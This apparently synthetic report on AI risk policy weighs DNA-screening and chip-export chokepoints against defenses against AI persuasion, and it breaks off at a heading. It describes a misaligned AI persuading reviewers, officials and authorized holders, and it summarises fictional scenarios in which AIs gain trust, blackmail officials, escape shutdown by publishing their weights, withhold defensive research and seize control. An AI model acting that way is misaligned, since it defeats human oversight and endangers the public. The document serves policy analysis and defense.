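# Whether physical chokepoints make separate defenses against AI persuasion unnecessary

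## What physical chokepoints and persuasion defenses are

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. To act in the physical world, such a system would probably need people's help, which it could get by persuading them. A society can defend against this by guarding the materials, machines and places those people would need, or by making the AI's persuasion less effective. Researchers and policymakers disagree about whether a society that does the first well has much reason to do the second.

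Suppose that over several months an AI persuades four people that releasing a dangerous virus would serve their cause. They have no virus, so they order synthetic DNA from a company that makes it. The company's software matches the order to a known pathogen. An employee asks where they work and what the DNA is for, gets no satisfactory answer, turns the order down and reports it. The company's screening stops the plan even though the AI succeeded in persuading all four people.

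The DNA order in this story is a chokepoint, a step that many harmful plans must go through and that so few parties run that someone can check it. The company was screening, which means checking an order, a customer or an employee against set criteria before granting goods or access. The employee is an operator, a person who applies a control day to day. Somebody else decided that the company would screen, chose the criteria and funded her salary. That role belongs to an authorizer, a person or body that sets, funds or can waive a control, such as a legislature, a minister or the head of a firm.

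Persuasion here means changing what people believe or do through communication, honest or deceptive. It doesn't include bribery or threats, which are named separately. The AI in the story used persuasion on the four customers, but it could instead have tried to turn the employee into an insider, someone with legitimate access who uses it for an unauthorized purpose. Or it could have worked on voters, officials and executives until the check itself weakened. This weakening is called erosion, and it includes repeal, lapse, exemption, underfunding and lax enforcement. Much of the disagreement is about how likely those other two routes are.

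### Materials

Researchers at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, worked with partners to assess more than 200 other points where a defender might step in, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) gives three reasons. Almost every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen needs synthetic DNA. A DNA order shows the seller who is buying and exactly what sequence they want, whereas a box of pipettes could be for anything. And gene-length DNA is hard to make well, so only about 200 companies in the world sell it, roughly 70% of them in the United States, China and the European Union.

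*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) describes how companies that make synthetic DNA usually screen customers and orders. The company verifies a customer's identity and basic legitimacy when the customer opens an account. When an order comes in, software compares it with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A common method checks whether a piece of the order resembles a regulated organism more closely than it resembles anything else on file. Most orders raise no flag and go straight to production. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that, for flagged orders, the industry's own 2009 protocol called for a human expert to accept the order, accept it subject to further checks on the customer, or reject it. US government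 guidance from 2010 added that the company should call the FBI about doubts it could not settle.

Comparing sequences is more mechanical than judging customers. Six leading software tools generally detect more than 95% of sequences of concern, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (Cerles, Dingus-Simmons and Casagrande, 2026). Rose and colleagues found no settled view of who counts as a legitimate buyer. Suppliers were deciding case by case whether a scientist needs earlier publications on the organism, for example, or whether company registration is enough for a diagnostics startup. A good explanation from the customer can therefore change the outcome at this stage. This is intended, since most people who order a flagged sequence have a proper use for it.

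The operators are the company's sequence reviewers and the staff who vet customers. Some of their work is moving to machines. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted customer checks cost $1.18 each, against $14.04 with a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. The authorizers are more scattered. Where no law applies, they are the heads of the supply companies. For buyers with federal life-science funding in the United States, a White House policy of November 2026 will require suppliers to send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA strand) through a verified screener. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the screeners, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative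 (NTI). The Department of Health and Human Services, with the Department of Agriculture, will keep the public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. NIST needs funding to do its part, so Congress is an authorizer too.

### Computing power

A misaligned AI might want chips to run more copies of itself or to train a successor. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, restricts advanced chips for other reasons, mainly concern about China, but also because the chips could aid foreign military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. The controls would still obstruct anyone they restrict, whatever their motive.

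An exporter first works out whether a sale needs a license, which depends on the chip and the customer. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the most advanced chips require a license if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, even if the buyer is a subsidiary somewhere else. If the sale needs a license, the exporter applies, and BIS considers the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence on them. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also review the application.

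Exporters have duties even when a sale needs no license. Many of the rules depend on what the seller knows about the buyer. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the general "Know Your Customer" guidance, a firm first decides whether a deal shows red flags. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds flags specific to chips, such as an unknown installation address or a data center that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run what it ordered. It advises sellers to get a signed certification of who will use the chips and for what, plus a written statement from the data center, ideally backed by a site visit or an outside auditor. Sites able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers containing these chips merit a closer look. Sellers may not escape these duties by deliberately avoiding information about the buyer.

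The people who operate the physical chokepoints are compliance staff at chip and server companies, licensing officers at BIS, their counterparts in three other departments, and the occasional auditor. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, has found that limited consultation and poor information-sharing compromise the integrity of the interagency reviews, so not every department counts as a full extra check.

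The authorizers include the President, who under the U.S. Code acts through the secretaries of commerce, defense, state and energy, the director of national intelligence, and others, using powers that Congress granted. Their decisions can matter more than anything an operator does. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Applications that would once have failed could now succeed, even if licensing officers were as careful as before.

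### Access

Some plans require no purchase, only a person who already has access to a pathogen laboratory, a weapons store or a control room. Here the chokepoint is permission to enter or to act. An applicant for a US security clearance fills in a long form about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and arrests. Investigators check the answers against records and may interview the applicant and people who know them. An adjudicator then weighs the results against 13 published guidelines, which cover concerns such as foreign influence, financial trouble and allegiance to the United States. A clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets of a given level, but they also need a work reason to see any particular one. The government continues to run automated searches of criminal and financial records after granting a clearance. Anyone who makes, holds, transfers or uses the most tightly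 regulated pathogens also needs government authorization. Epstein and colleagues note that the same applies to certain viral genomes that could themselves produce infectious virus.

The two-person rule requires two authorized people to approve an action before it can happen, so less depends on whether vetting was right to trust either one. US nuclear forces use a strict form, in which each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Rose and colleagues suggest a similar check for DNA orders. Before shipping, a supplier could ask for a second approver at the customer's institution, preferably its biosafety officer, in case someone is misusing a legitimate account. How much a second person lowers the risk depends on whether the argument that persuaded the first would also persuade the second.

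The operators at a sensitive site are the investigators and adjudicators, the guards, the supervisors who notice when a colleague behaves oddly, and both members of any two-person team. The people under scrutiny are often operators themselves, unlike a DNA company's customers. The director of national intelligence sets clearance standards across the US government, and agency heads run the programs and can make exceptions. In a private laboratory or an AI company, management holds most of that authority.

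### Persuasion defenses

A persuasion defense is a measure whose purpose is to stop or blunt persuasion itself. It is broad if it protects the public and narrow if it protects a few people in key posts. The main types look like this:

- Testing models for manipulation: before release, a developer or outside evaluator has the model try to change the minds of volunteers or simulated users, by fair means or deceptive ones, and measures how far they move.
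- Disclosure rules: a California law in force since 2019, for example, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.
- Public education: schools, governments or media groups teach people to recognize common manipulation techniques before they meet them.
- Protection of people in key posts: a DNA company might train its reviewers to expect patient and friendly approaches, or have them confirm unusual requests through a separate channel.

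That last type is close to the chokepoints, so this report separates the two by purpose. Two-person rules long predate persuasive AI and guard against bribery, blackmail and error, so they count as part of the chokepoint. Training a licensing officer to recognize an AI that is trying to win her trust in order to influence her counts as a narrow persuasion defense. Someone who counted that training as a better chokepoint would conclude that persuasion defenses add less, even if they agreed on all the facts.

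### The question

The question is how much a persuasion defense adds when the chokepoints are already good. A chokepoint is good here if it works as designed today, with honest operators and the current rules in force. This leaves open what happens when someone tries to change those people or rules. If "good" meant that nobody could ever talk their way past the control or lobby it away, a persuasion defense would add nothing by definition. The question also covers only plans that have to pass a chokepoint. An AI could swing an election or empty people's savings accounts without any controlled input, and a persuasion defense may well be useful there, but that is a separate argument.

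Write R(C) for the risk of catastrophe with good chokepoints alone, and R(C+D) for the risk once a persuasion defense joins them. What the defense adds is

R(C) − R(C+D).

The defense is *unnecessary* if this difference is close to zero, and *lower priority* if the difference per dollar spent on the defense is smaller than the reduction per dollar from some other use of the money, such as hiring more DNA reviewers.

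People easily confuse the claim that persuasion defenses are a lower priority than chokepoints with the claim that they are unnecessary. Suppose, hypothetically, that good chokepoints leave a risk of 10 in 1,000 over some period. Spending $100 million on a public persuasion defense would lower it to 8, while spending the same sum on stronger screening would lower it to 5. The persuasion defense is a lower priority because screening reduces risk two and a half times as much per dollar, but it would still remove a fifth of the risk that the chokepoints left. Now suppose that spending $1 million to train a few hundred screeners and licensing officers to resist persuasion would lower the risk from 10 to 9.9. That reduction is small enough to overlook when comparing totals, but it is twice as large per dollar as the reduction from screening.

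## The case that physical chokepoints are enough

Someone who thinks that good chokepoints make persuasion defenses unnecessary could reason as follows:

1. Causing harm on a massive scale takes physical inputs that are hard to get.
2. So few suppliers handle these inputs that someone can check every buyer.
3. The check works whatever the buyer's motive, and whoever persuaded him to buy.
4. Defenders can test a check and repair it, but they have no good way to measure whether people have become harder to persuade.

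If all these premises are true, a society with good checks gains very little by also defending against persuasion. No author appears to have defended that full conclusion in print. Several have defended one or more of the premises, usually while arguing about something else, and some of these authors want a much wider range of defenses than the conclusion implies is needed.

### Inputs, suppliers and motives

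The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, argue that biological attacks would still face physical obstacles even if AI made the information easy to get. An attacker has to procure materials, access specialized equipment and apply tacit know-how, which people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that defenders intervene at these later steps by improving the screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking dangerous materials more closely. They also propose that trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with an AI's help to find gaps in those controls.

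Weapons that nobody has built yet face a further obstacle, because developing them takes precision factories, particular raw materials and many rounds of testing. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale. An AI could greatly shorten the design work, and perhaps some of the testing, but it would still need someone to build the weapon.

The argument is strongest for inputs with few suppliers. Synthetic DNA is a good example, since IFP counted only about 200 companies that sell it in gene-length pieces, and enriched uranium is a better one. Kapoor and Narayanan note that nuclear nonproliferation was enforceable because the weapons depend on a material that is hard to do without, and that it still required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They see no equivalent for AI. Rivals can match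 the best models within months, so they think chip export controls do little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. The same controls might still stop a misaligned AI from buying enough chips to run a million copies of itself, so how well a chokepoint works depends on what the defender wants to prevent.

A check on an order doesn't depend on why the buyer wants the goods. Kapoor and Narayanan say that their proposed measures help regardless of whether the biological risk comes from AI. The DNA company's software compares a sequence with its list in the same way whether a chatbot, a cult leader or a private grudge led to the order. A defense against persuasion, by contrast, has to handle whatever approach the AI chooses, and the AI can change its approach. This advantage is smaller when staff vet the customer, because an AI could help the customer write a convincing account of his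 research.

### More than one line of defense

Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint." They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, which spreads defenses widely. They were writing about access to powerful AI models, and arguing against letting governments decide which models companies may release. Their reasoning also applies to a DNA chokepoint, because if one barrier holds back all of the harm, breaking it lets all of the harm through. They do not discuss persuasion defenses. Their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, so they are not obvious supporters of planning for an AI that recruits accomplices.

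In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner reaches a similar position by looking at costs. Building the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but once somebody has reached a given level of ability, matching it gets cheaper very quickly. A capability may require a world-class computing cluster at first and run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

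Toner would use the delay before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which a society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She suggests tighter screening of access to key biological services and materials, broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease detection, though she offers these as a sketch and says she is no expert in biosecurity. Only the screening is a chokepoint, and the other measures limit the damage after someone gets past it. They would also leave less risk for a persuasion defense to remove, so someone who thinks chokepoints are enough has reason to welcome them.

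Toner says her argument does not cover AI takeover. She writes that people have long experience with dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none with machines smarter than themselves, so she is less hopeful that adapting would work. Citing her in support of chokepoints against a misaligned AI therefore applies her argument to a case she excluded.

### Testing, and how good the checks must be

The biggest practical advantage of a physical check is probably that it can be tested. A team playing the attacker can place disguised orders with DNA companies, count how many get through, and place them again after the companies have fixed their software. A public course on manipulation is much harder to test, because nobody can ethically run a trial in which an AI tries to talk people into mass murder. The organizers can find out whether graduates recognize the tricks they were taught, but a misaligned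 AI could use other tricks and spend months on each person.

The effectiveness of physical chokepoints is easier to measure than that of persuasion defenses, but the difference is smaller for narrow persuasion defenses. A DNA synthesis company could have an AI try to talk its reviewers into approving a harmless test order that they should refuse, then train the reviewers and try again. The difficulty lies mainly in measuring how well a whole public is protected.

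Some arithmetic shows how good the checks would have to be. Suppose that an AI persuades n separate groups to attempt an attack, and that each group has the same chance q of getting past every obstacle, whatever happens to the others. The chance that at least one group succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose also that a persuasion defense would halve the number of groups, from 20 to 10. These are invented numbers, but they show the pattern:

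| Chance that any one group succeeds (q) | Risk with 20 groups | Risk with 10 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The persuasion defense removes 24 percentage points of risk when each group has a 5% chance of succeeding, but only a tenth of a point when each has a 0.01% chance. So physical chokepoints can be enough, but only if they are very effective together. Screening software that misses a few percent of dangerous sequences would not be enough alone. Customer checks, the laboratory work and the difficulty of spreading a pathogen would have to stop nearly everyone the software lets through. Even then, the persuasion defense halves the risk, and if the catastrophe is bad enough, removing a tenth of a percentage point may be worth paying for.

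The formula also assumes that persuasion affects only the number of groups. If an AI can also raise q, by persuading a reviewer or the people who fund her work, the table understates how much a persuasion defense adds.

### How hard the physical steps are

For the most extreme plans, q may be very small. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

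The RAND team examined three routes to human extinction. Nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, even if an AI launched all the world's 12,000 or more warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. Heating the planet with carbon dioxide would not be enough, but some industrial gases are far more potent, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could leave Earth uninhabitable. The AI would have to organize that production without anyone stopping it. Vermeer calls all these plans immensely challenging. In the report itself, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could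 not rule out extinction through pathogens, and noted that an AI would need either human helpers or generally capable robots to do the physical work.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed: the goal of causing extinction, control over the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and a way to keep running once its human maintainers were gone. Without any one of them, the plan would fail. This supports chokepoints, since keeping the AI away from the physical systems would be enough to stop it, but so would making it unable to persuade anyone. The list does not show which is easier, so a defender of chokepoints has to rely on the claim that physical checks are easier to test and repair. Vermeer leans toward physical measures. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the potent gases and better pandemic surveillance,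 as well as investment in AI safety research.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that the study set too high a threshold, because an AI that wanted control would not have to kill everyone, or even most people. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to pursue its other goals. The reply adds that an AI might hire people, or spread stories that made the public unwilling to resist.

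A good objection to relying on RAND's result here is that the difficulty of reaching every island and mountain village is poor evidence of how hard it would be to kill a million people in a few large cities. That smaller attack would still be a catastrophe, and it would need fewer materials and steps, so there would be fewer places to stop it.

### Limits on persuasion

The argument is easier to make if AI persuasion is weak, because AI will then persuade fewer groups to try anything. One reason to expect limits is that much human persuasion works through exchange. An employer can offer money, a friend can offer company and a leader can offer status, while an AI that only has words has less to give. It could pay people, but that would be bribery, and authorities can trace payments and freeze accounts. It could recruit a human figurehead, but then it would depend on that person's loyalty.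 Another limit is that listeners can end the conversation.

The most famous persuaders seem to have depended heavily on circumstances. Rasputin gained great influence over the last Russian tsar and his wife, but they had a very ill son whom they believed he could heal, and his charm didn't stop the men who murdered him. Hypnosis, which comes closest to the popular idea of irresistible words, seems to work only on willing subjects and not to make people harm themselves or others. Words that could make anyone do anything may not exist. If they do, to find them an AI would probably need to know much more about a listener's brain than a conversation reveals.

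Experiments on AI persuasion have since discredited the view of some skeptics who went further and doubted that AI would acquire social skills at all. The other limits are more plausible, but they concern what an AI could do to a given person. An AI that talks with millions of people can look for the few who are lonely, angry or already half convinced. It can also earn trust by giving good advice for a year before it asks for anything.

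How much these limits help therefore depends on whom the AI needs to persuade. It can pick buyers from the whole population, but it has much less choice about who reviews orders at a DNA company or who sits on the committee that funds the inspectors. It could still look for the most persuadable reviewer across 200 companies. Someone who thinks chokepoints are enough can concede that an AI will find willing buyers, but not that it will find willing reviewers.

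### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a useful test because it had followers, money and a wish to kill on a large scale. It began as a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in the 1980s. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, puts its worldwide membership at 20,000 to 40,000 and reports one leader's estimate that it was worth about $1.5 billion in March 1995. It was good at recruiting scientists and engineers, though most were young and inexperienced. Ordinary human persuasion was enough to assemble a technical staff for mass murder, so a defense that relied on people refusing to join would have failed.

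Aum's persuasion had limits. In 1990 the cult ran candidates for parliament and spent millions of dollars, but won only a token number of votes, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. It also tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical weapons engineers, as Olson recounts. Just before the 1995 subway attack, a member assigned to load sprayers with a toxin chose to leave it out. Asahara had about a dozen close followers who personally carried out his killings and attacks, but he couldn't win over voters and couldn't always recruit the specialists he needed.

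Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons program failed completely. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) examines why, using interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, says the cult brewed an estimated 450 metric tons of liquid that should have contained botulinum toxin and sprayed large volumes of it around Tokyo and near two US naval bases. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, including a member who had nearly drowned in a fermenting tank. A later effort with anthrax also harmed no one. The head of the program had studied veterinary medicine and virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria. Richard Danzig, who led the study, said when presenting it that this experience matters because growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can "follow the recipe" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical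 Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

Controls on materials may have helped too. Aum avoided buying bacteria from the legitimate collections that supply researchers, presumably because it feared that investigators could trace the purchase, Bleek writes. For botulinum it dug up soil instead, and it most likely failed because it never obtained or isolated the right bacteria. If so, the fear of being traced did much to stop the cult, without any supplier having to refuse an order. For anthrax, one sympathizer got around this control by giving the cult a strain, possibly obtained through a contact at a university with a large collection. Fortunately, it was a vaccine strain.

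Bleek warns against generalizing from a group as strange as Aum, and its failure had so many causes that removing any one might not have changed the result. Aum was also persistent. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, an article about another cult, counts ten failed attempts by Aum to spread anthrax or botulinum toxin. Repeated attempts by one group create more chances to find a gap, just as attempts by more groups would.

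Know-how is the part of this protection that AI is most likely to weaken. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments which count on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. Danzig already thought recipes were enough for chemistry, so this example shows less about growing bacteria. The paper also cites past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses, which are more relevant. If an AI can coach a beginner through work that Aum's virologist could not do, then controls on materials and access have to stop people who would once have failed in the laboratory.

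Aum had little trouble getting the knowledge or supplies for its chemical weapons. It built a plant designed to make thousands of kilograms of the nerve agent sarin a year, with first-rate equipment that Olson says it bought over the counter, and it bought the raw materials through front companies. In June 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people. In March 1995 it released more on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and injuring thousands. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), by the staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that chemical weapons experts told the staff tens of thousands could easily have died if the cult had not made mistakes in preparing and dispersing the sarin.

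The cult met some controls abroad, with mixed results. In 1993 it tried to buy a laser measuring system from Zygo, a Connecticut company. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reports that Zygo became suspicious and contacted the export licensing authorities, and the sale never went through. The same year, Australian customs officers searched a group of members who had arrived with a huge amount of excess baggage, and seized all of their chemicals. The cult then had its real estate agent and its geologist, both Australian citizens, buy replacements for cash from local wholesalers, where there was no check like the one at the border. US export rules also left a gap, because they restricted sales of some advanced software to countries such as China and so had no effect on a dangerous group in Japan.

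The Aum Shinrikyo case is weak evidence that the chokepoints of its day were good, but much stronger evidence that good ones could have stopped the cult. Its sarin program required purchases large enough to trace. According to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, police in Nagano prefecture traced raw materials for sarin to one of the cult's front companies within a month of the Matsumoto attack. They made this connection almost eight months before the Tokyo attack. If sellers had been required to ask what the chemicals were for and report suspicious answers, they could have raised the alarm before either attack.

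## The case that persuasion gets around physical chokepoints

A check on chemical sales could have stopped Aum Shinrikyo, but a sufficiently persuasive AI might get around such a check by winning over the person who carries it out, the people who decide whether to require it, or an institution that already has what the AI needs.

### Three routes

In the plan to order a virus's DNA, an AI taking the operator route targets the employee who reviews flagged orders. It could write a convincing account of the customers' research, or befriend her online for months before asking a favor. If she approves the order, the company ships the DNA even though its rules haven't changed. But the damage she can do is limited, because a colleague might still refuse the next order and her decision leaves a record that an auditor could find. Past insider cases give some idea of how often people in such jobs betray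 their employers.

On the authorizer route, the AI persuades someone to change the employee's instructions, and she follows the new ones. A minister might exempt certain customers, a legislature might not fund the inspectors, or the head of the company might stop vetting universities. One such decision can cover thousands of orders. BIS's switch to case-by-case review for some chip exports to China, which followed lobbying by chip companies, was similarly broad. But these decisions are usually public, so opponents can fight them and a later government can reverse them.

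The holder route goes through a holder, a person or institution already entitled to the input, such as a government laboratory that stores the virus or an AI company with its own data centers. Nobody has to lie on an order form or break a rule. If the laboratory orders more DNA, the supplier confirms that the institution and its permit are real and approves the sale. If the AI company gives its AI more of the chips it already owns, there is no sale to check. The holder doesn't have to be an insider misusing his access, since the head of an AI company may have the authority to hand over more chips.

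The holder route is the most serious objection to relying on chokepoints. A chokepoint keeps restricted items from people who aren't allowed to have them, but it can do little about an authorized holder who acts on an AI's bad advice. The case for chokepoints assumes in part that a check works whatever the buyer's motive. But screening software that doesn't take motive into account can't detect when a government laboratory wants a sequence for a harmful purpose.

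In the earlier example, an AI persuades 20 groups of outsiders, each with a 0.01% chance of getting past every obstacle, so the risk is 0.2%. If there is also a 1% chance that the AI gains enough trust at one well-equipped institution to cause the same catastrophe, the total rises to about 1.2%. Making the checks on outsiders ten times better would lower it only to 1.02%, whereas halving the chance at the institution would lower it to 0.7%. These numbers are also invented, but they show how the route through existing holders could account for most of the risk once the checks on outsiders are good.

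Holders of physical inputs face some controls, such as two-person rules and inspections. Being entitled to one input also doesn't give a holder access to the others. For example, a company with a hundred thousand chips has no smallpox. An AI that relied on persuading holders would need to persuade one with a great deal of physical power, or several at once.

### The exchange over *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive. In one of its two endings, a fictional US company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its best AI is misaligned, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. That AI designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve its own aims. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials in the US government, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours every day. It convinces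 the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument about the US in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones where they waive red tape and let AI direct the work. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. The American and Chinese AIs then negotiate a joint successor, Consensus-1, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

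Agent-5 mostly follows the rules, because it would lose a lot if it were caught. It trades favors and may blackmail a stubborn official, neither of which counts as persuasion here, but it gets most of its power from people who take its advice. By the time it might want DNA or chips, the governments that would have controlled the supply have already let AI build and run the factories.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticized this ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He expected slower progress, but accepted the story's pace for the sake of argument. He objected that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are, even though the story includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He considered takeover by biology, hacking or persuasion far from certain.

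Buterin suggests that better air quality could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, and that telling people immediately that they are infected could cut it threefold. Even a crude boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would reduce spread by a factor of 18, which he thinks would be enough to stop measles. He concedes that an all-out biological attack would still be extremely dangerous. But an AI already in a comfortable position might not risk an attack that had a good chance of partly failing.

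Like the antivirals and stockpiles Toner suggests, these measures are not chokepoints, but they too depend on people who could be persuaded. Buterin lists three conditions for them to work: local authorities that are not all under the AI's control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack every country's defenses at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. The last condition means that physical defense needs some defense against persuasion, because air filters will not protect people if officials have been persuaded that nobody needs them.

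Buterin therefore wants both kinds of defense. To resist persuasion, he proposes a less centralized media and AI that runs on a person's own device and serves that person's interests. An early example is a Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and false rumors. Buterin doubts that everyone would adopt such tools fast enough for the story's timeline, so he thinks it matters most that politicians, civil servants and some corporate staff have them, which would be a narrow defense against persuasion.

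Buterin also warns that a powerful AI could take over top-down defenses and use them to attack. He is thinking mainly of a dominant power that watches everyone for threats, but a licensing system shares some of this weakness. Whoever controls the list of approved chip buyers could use it to keep chips from a company building a rival AI.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his story, and that careful preparation by a friendly AI of similar ability could foil any particular weapon. But he didn't think this would save humanity once the hostile AI's company and the US government trusted it. Even if France protected its power grid from hackers, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies. In this scenario, the AI doesn't need to sneak past physical controls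 because the people who trust it have given it the physical means it needs.

He also asked who would build Buterin's loyal AI. In the story, no rival company has a trustworthy AI that is nearly as capable. The Chinese company comes closest, but its AI is misaligned too, and American leaders would be right not to trust it.

### Whether defenders would have an AI of their own

Much of the discussion under Kokotajlo's post was about this point. Abram Demski, an AI researcher, argued that the defensive technology in Buterin's picture would come from AI, and that in the story all the best AIs are allied with each other. If an air filter or a vaccine would block their takeover, they could fail to invent it or deliver a poor version. He added that having more AI companies might not help, because they would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

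Tom Davidson, another researcher, thought people might catch an AI doing this. OpenBrain's staff could ask it for the 50 most promising defenses and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had a great idea the AI had missed, that would be some evidence that it was holding back, and the company could train it to stop. He doubted a company would go to so much trouble, and wasn't sure how much it would help.

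Kokotajlo replied that the evidence would never be clear enough. He compared OpenBrain's staff to the public today, who don't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power. Even if outside experts listed the ten best ways for OpenAI to prevent that, and OpenAI was doing none of them, people would not agree that this proved bad intent. Lukas Finnveden, also a researcher, answered that a few nonprofits would have little effect on OpenAI, but the US government and most of civil society together would have a lot. He thought an entire company that distrusted its AI would be more like the government and civil society acting together. Kokotajlo accepted this, as he had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and a few junior employees who didn't.

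That concession makes his argument depend on trust. If OpenBrain's leaders distrust Agent-5, they can test its work, restrict it and ask someone else. Whether they distrust it depends partly on persuasion, and most chokepoints don't affect that.

The two men also disagreed about how close a rival would have to be. Kokotajlo feared that friendly AIs six months behind would lose, and would have felt better with several US companies within three months of the leader, provided at least one had an AI that could be trusted. Davidson thought six months might be fine, because building large-scale physical infrastructure takes years. This supports the chokepoint view, since an AI that needs factories gives its opponents time, but in *AI 2027* the governments use that time to help the AI build.

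*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later scenario written in early 2026 with help from Kokotajlo's team, gives the defenders what Buterin wanted, in the form of a trustworthy American AI called Elara-3. Elara-3 and human experts examine Agent-4, the misaligned AI that preceded Agent-5 in the original story, and the President then orders OpenBrain to shut it down. But Agent-4 has already escaped. It publishes its own weights, the files needed to run a copy, and writes to leaders in several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and that countries without it will fall behind.

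The United States responds with something like a chokepoint on computing power. It offers other countries a share of 15% of its AI computing power if they let American inspectors check their large data centers for Agent-4. More than a dozen refuse, including Russia, India and Brazil. They already have the machines, and no other state can stop them from running what they like. Many of the countries that use Agent-4 are desperate for an advantage and put it in charge of targeting drones and missiles.

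Even so, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, so they settle for a deal that gives them three-quarters of outer space and leaves Earth alone. An independent AI on the human side seems to make a large difference, though it doesn't block the holder route. Both scenarios are fiction, so they can show that a chain of events is coherent but are weak evidence of how likely it is. Governments' reluctance to give up a technology their rivals have does seem realistic.

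### Advisers and proxies

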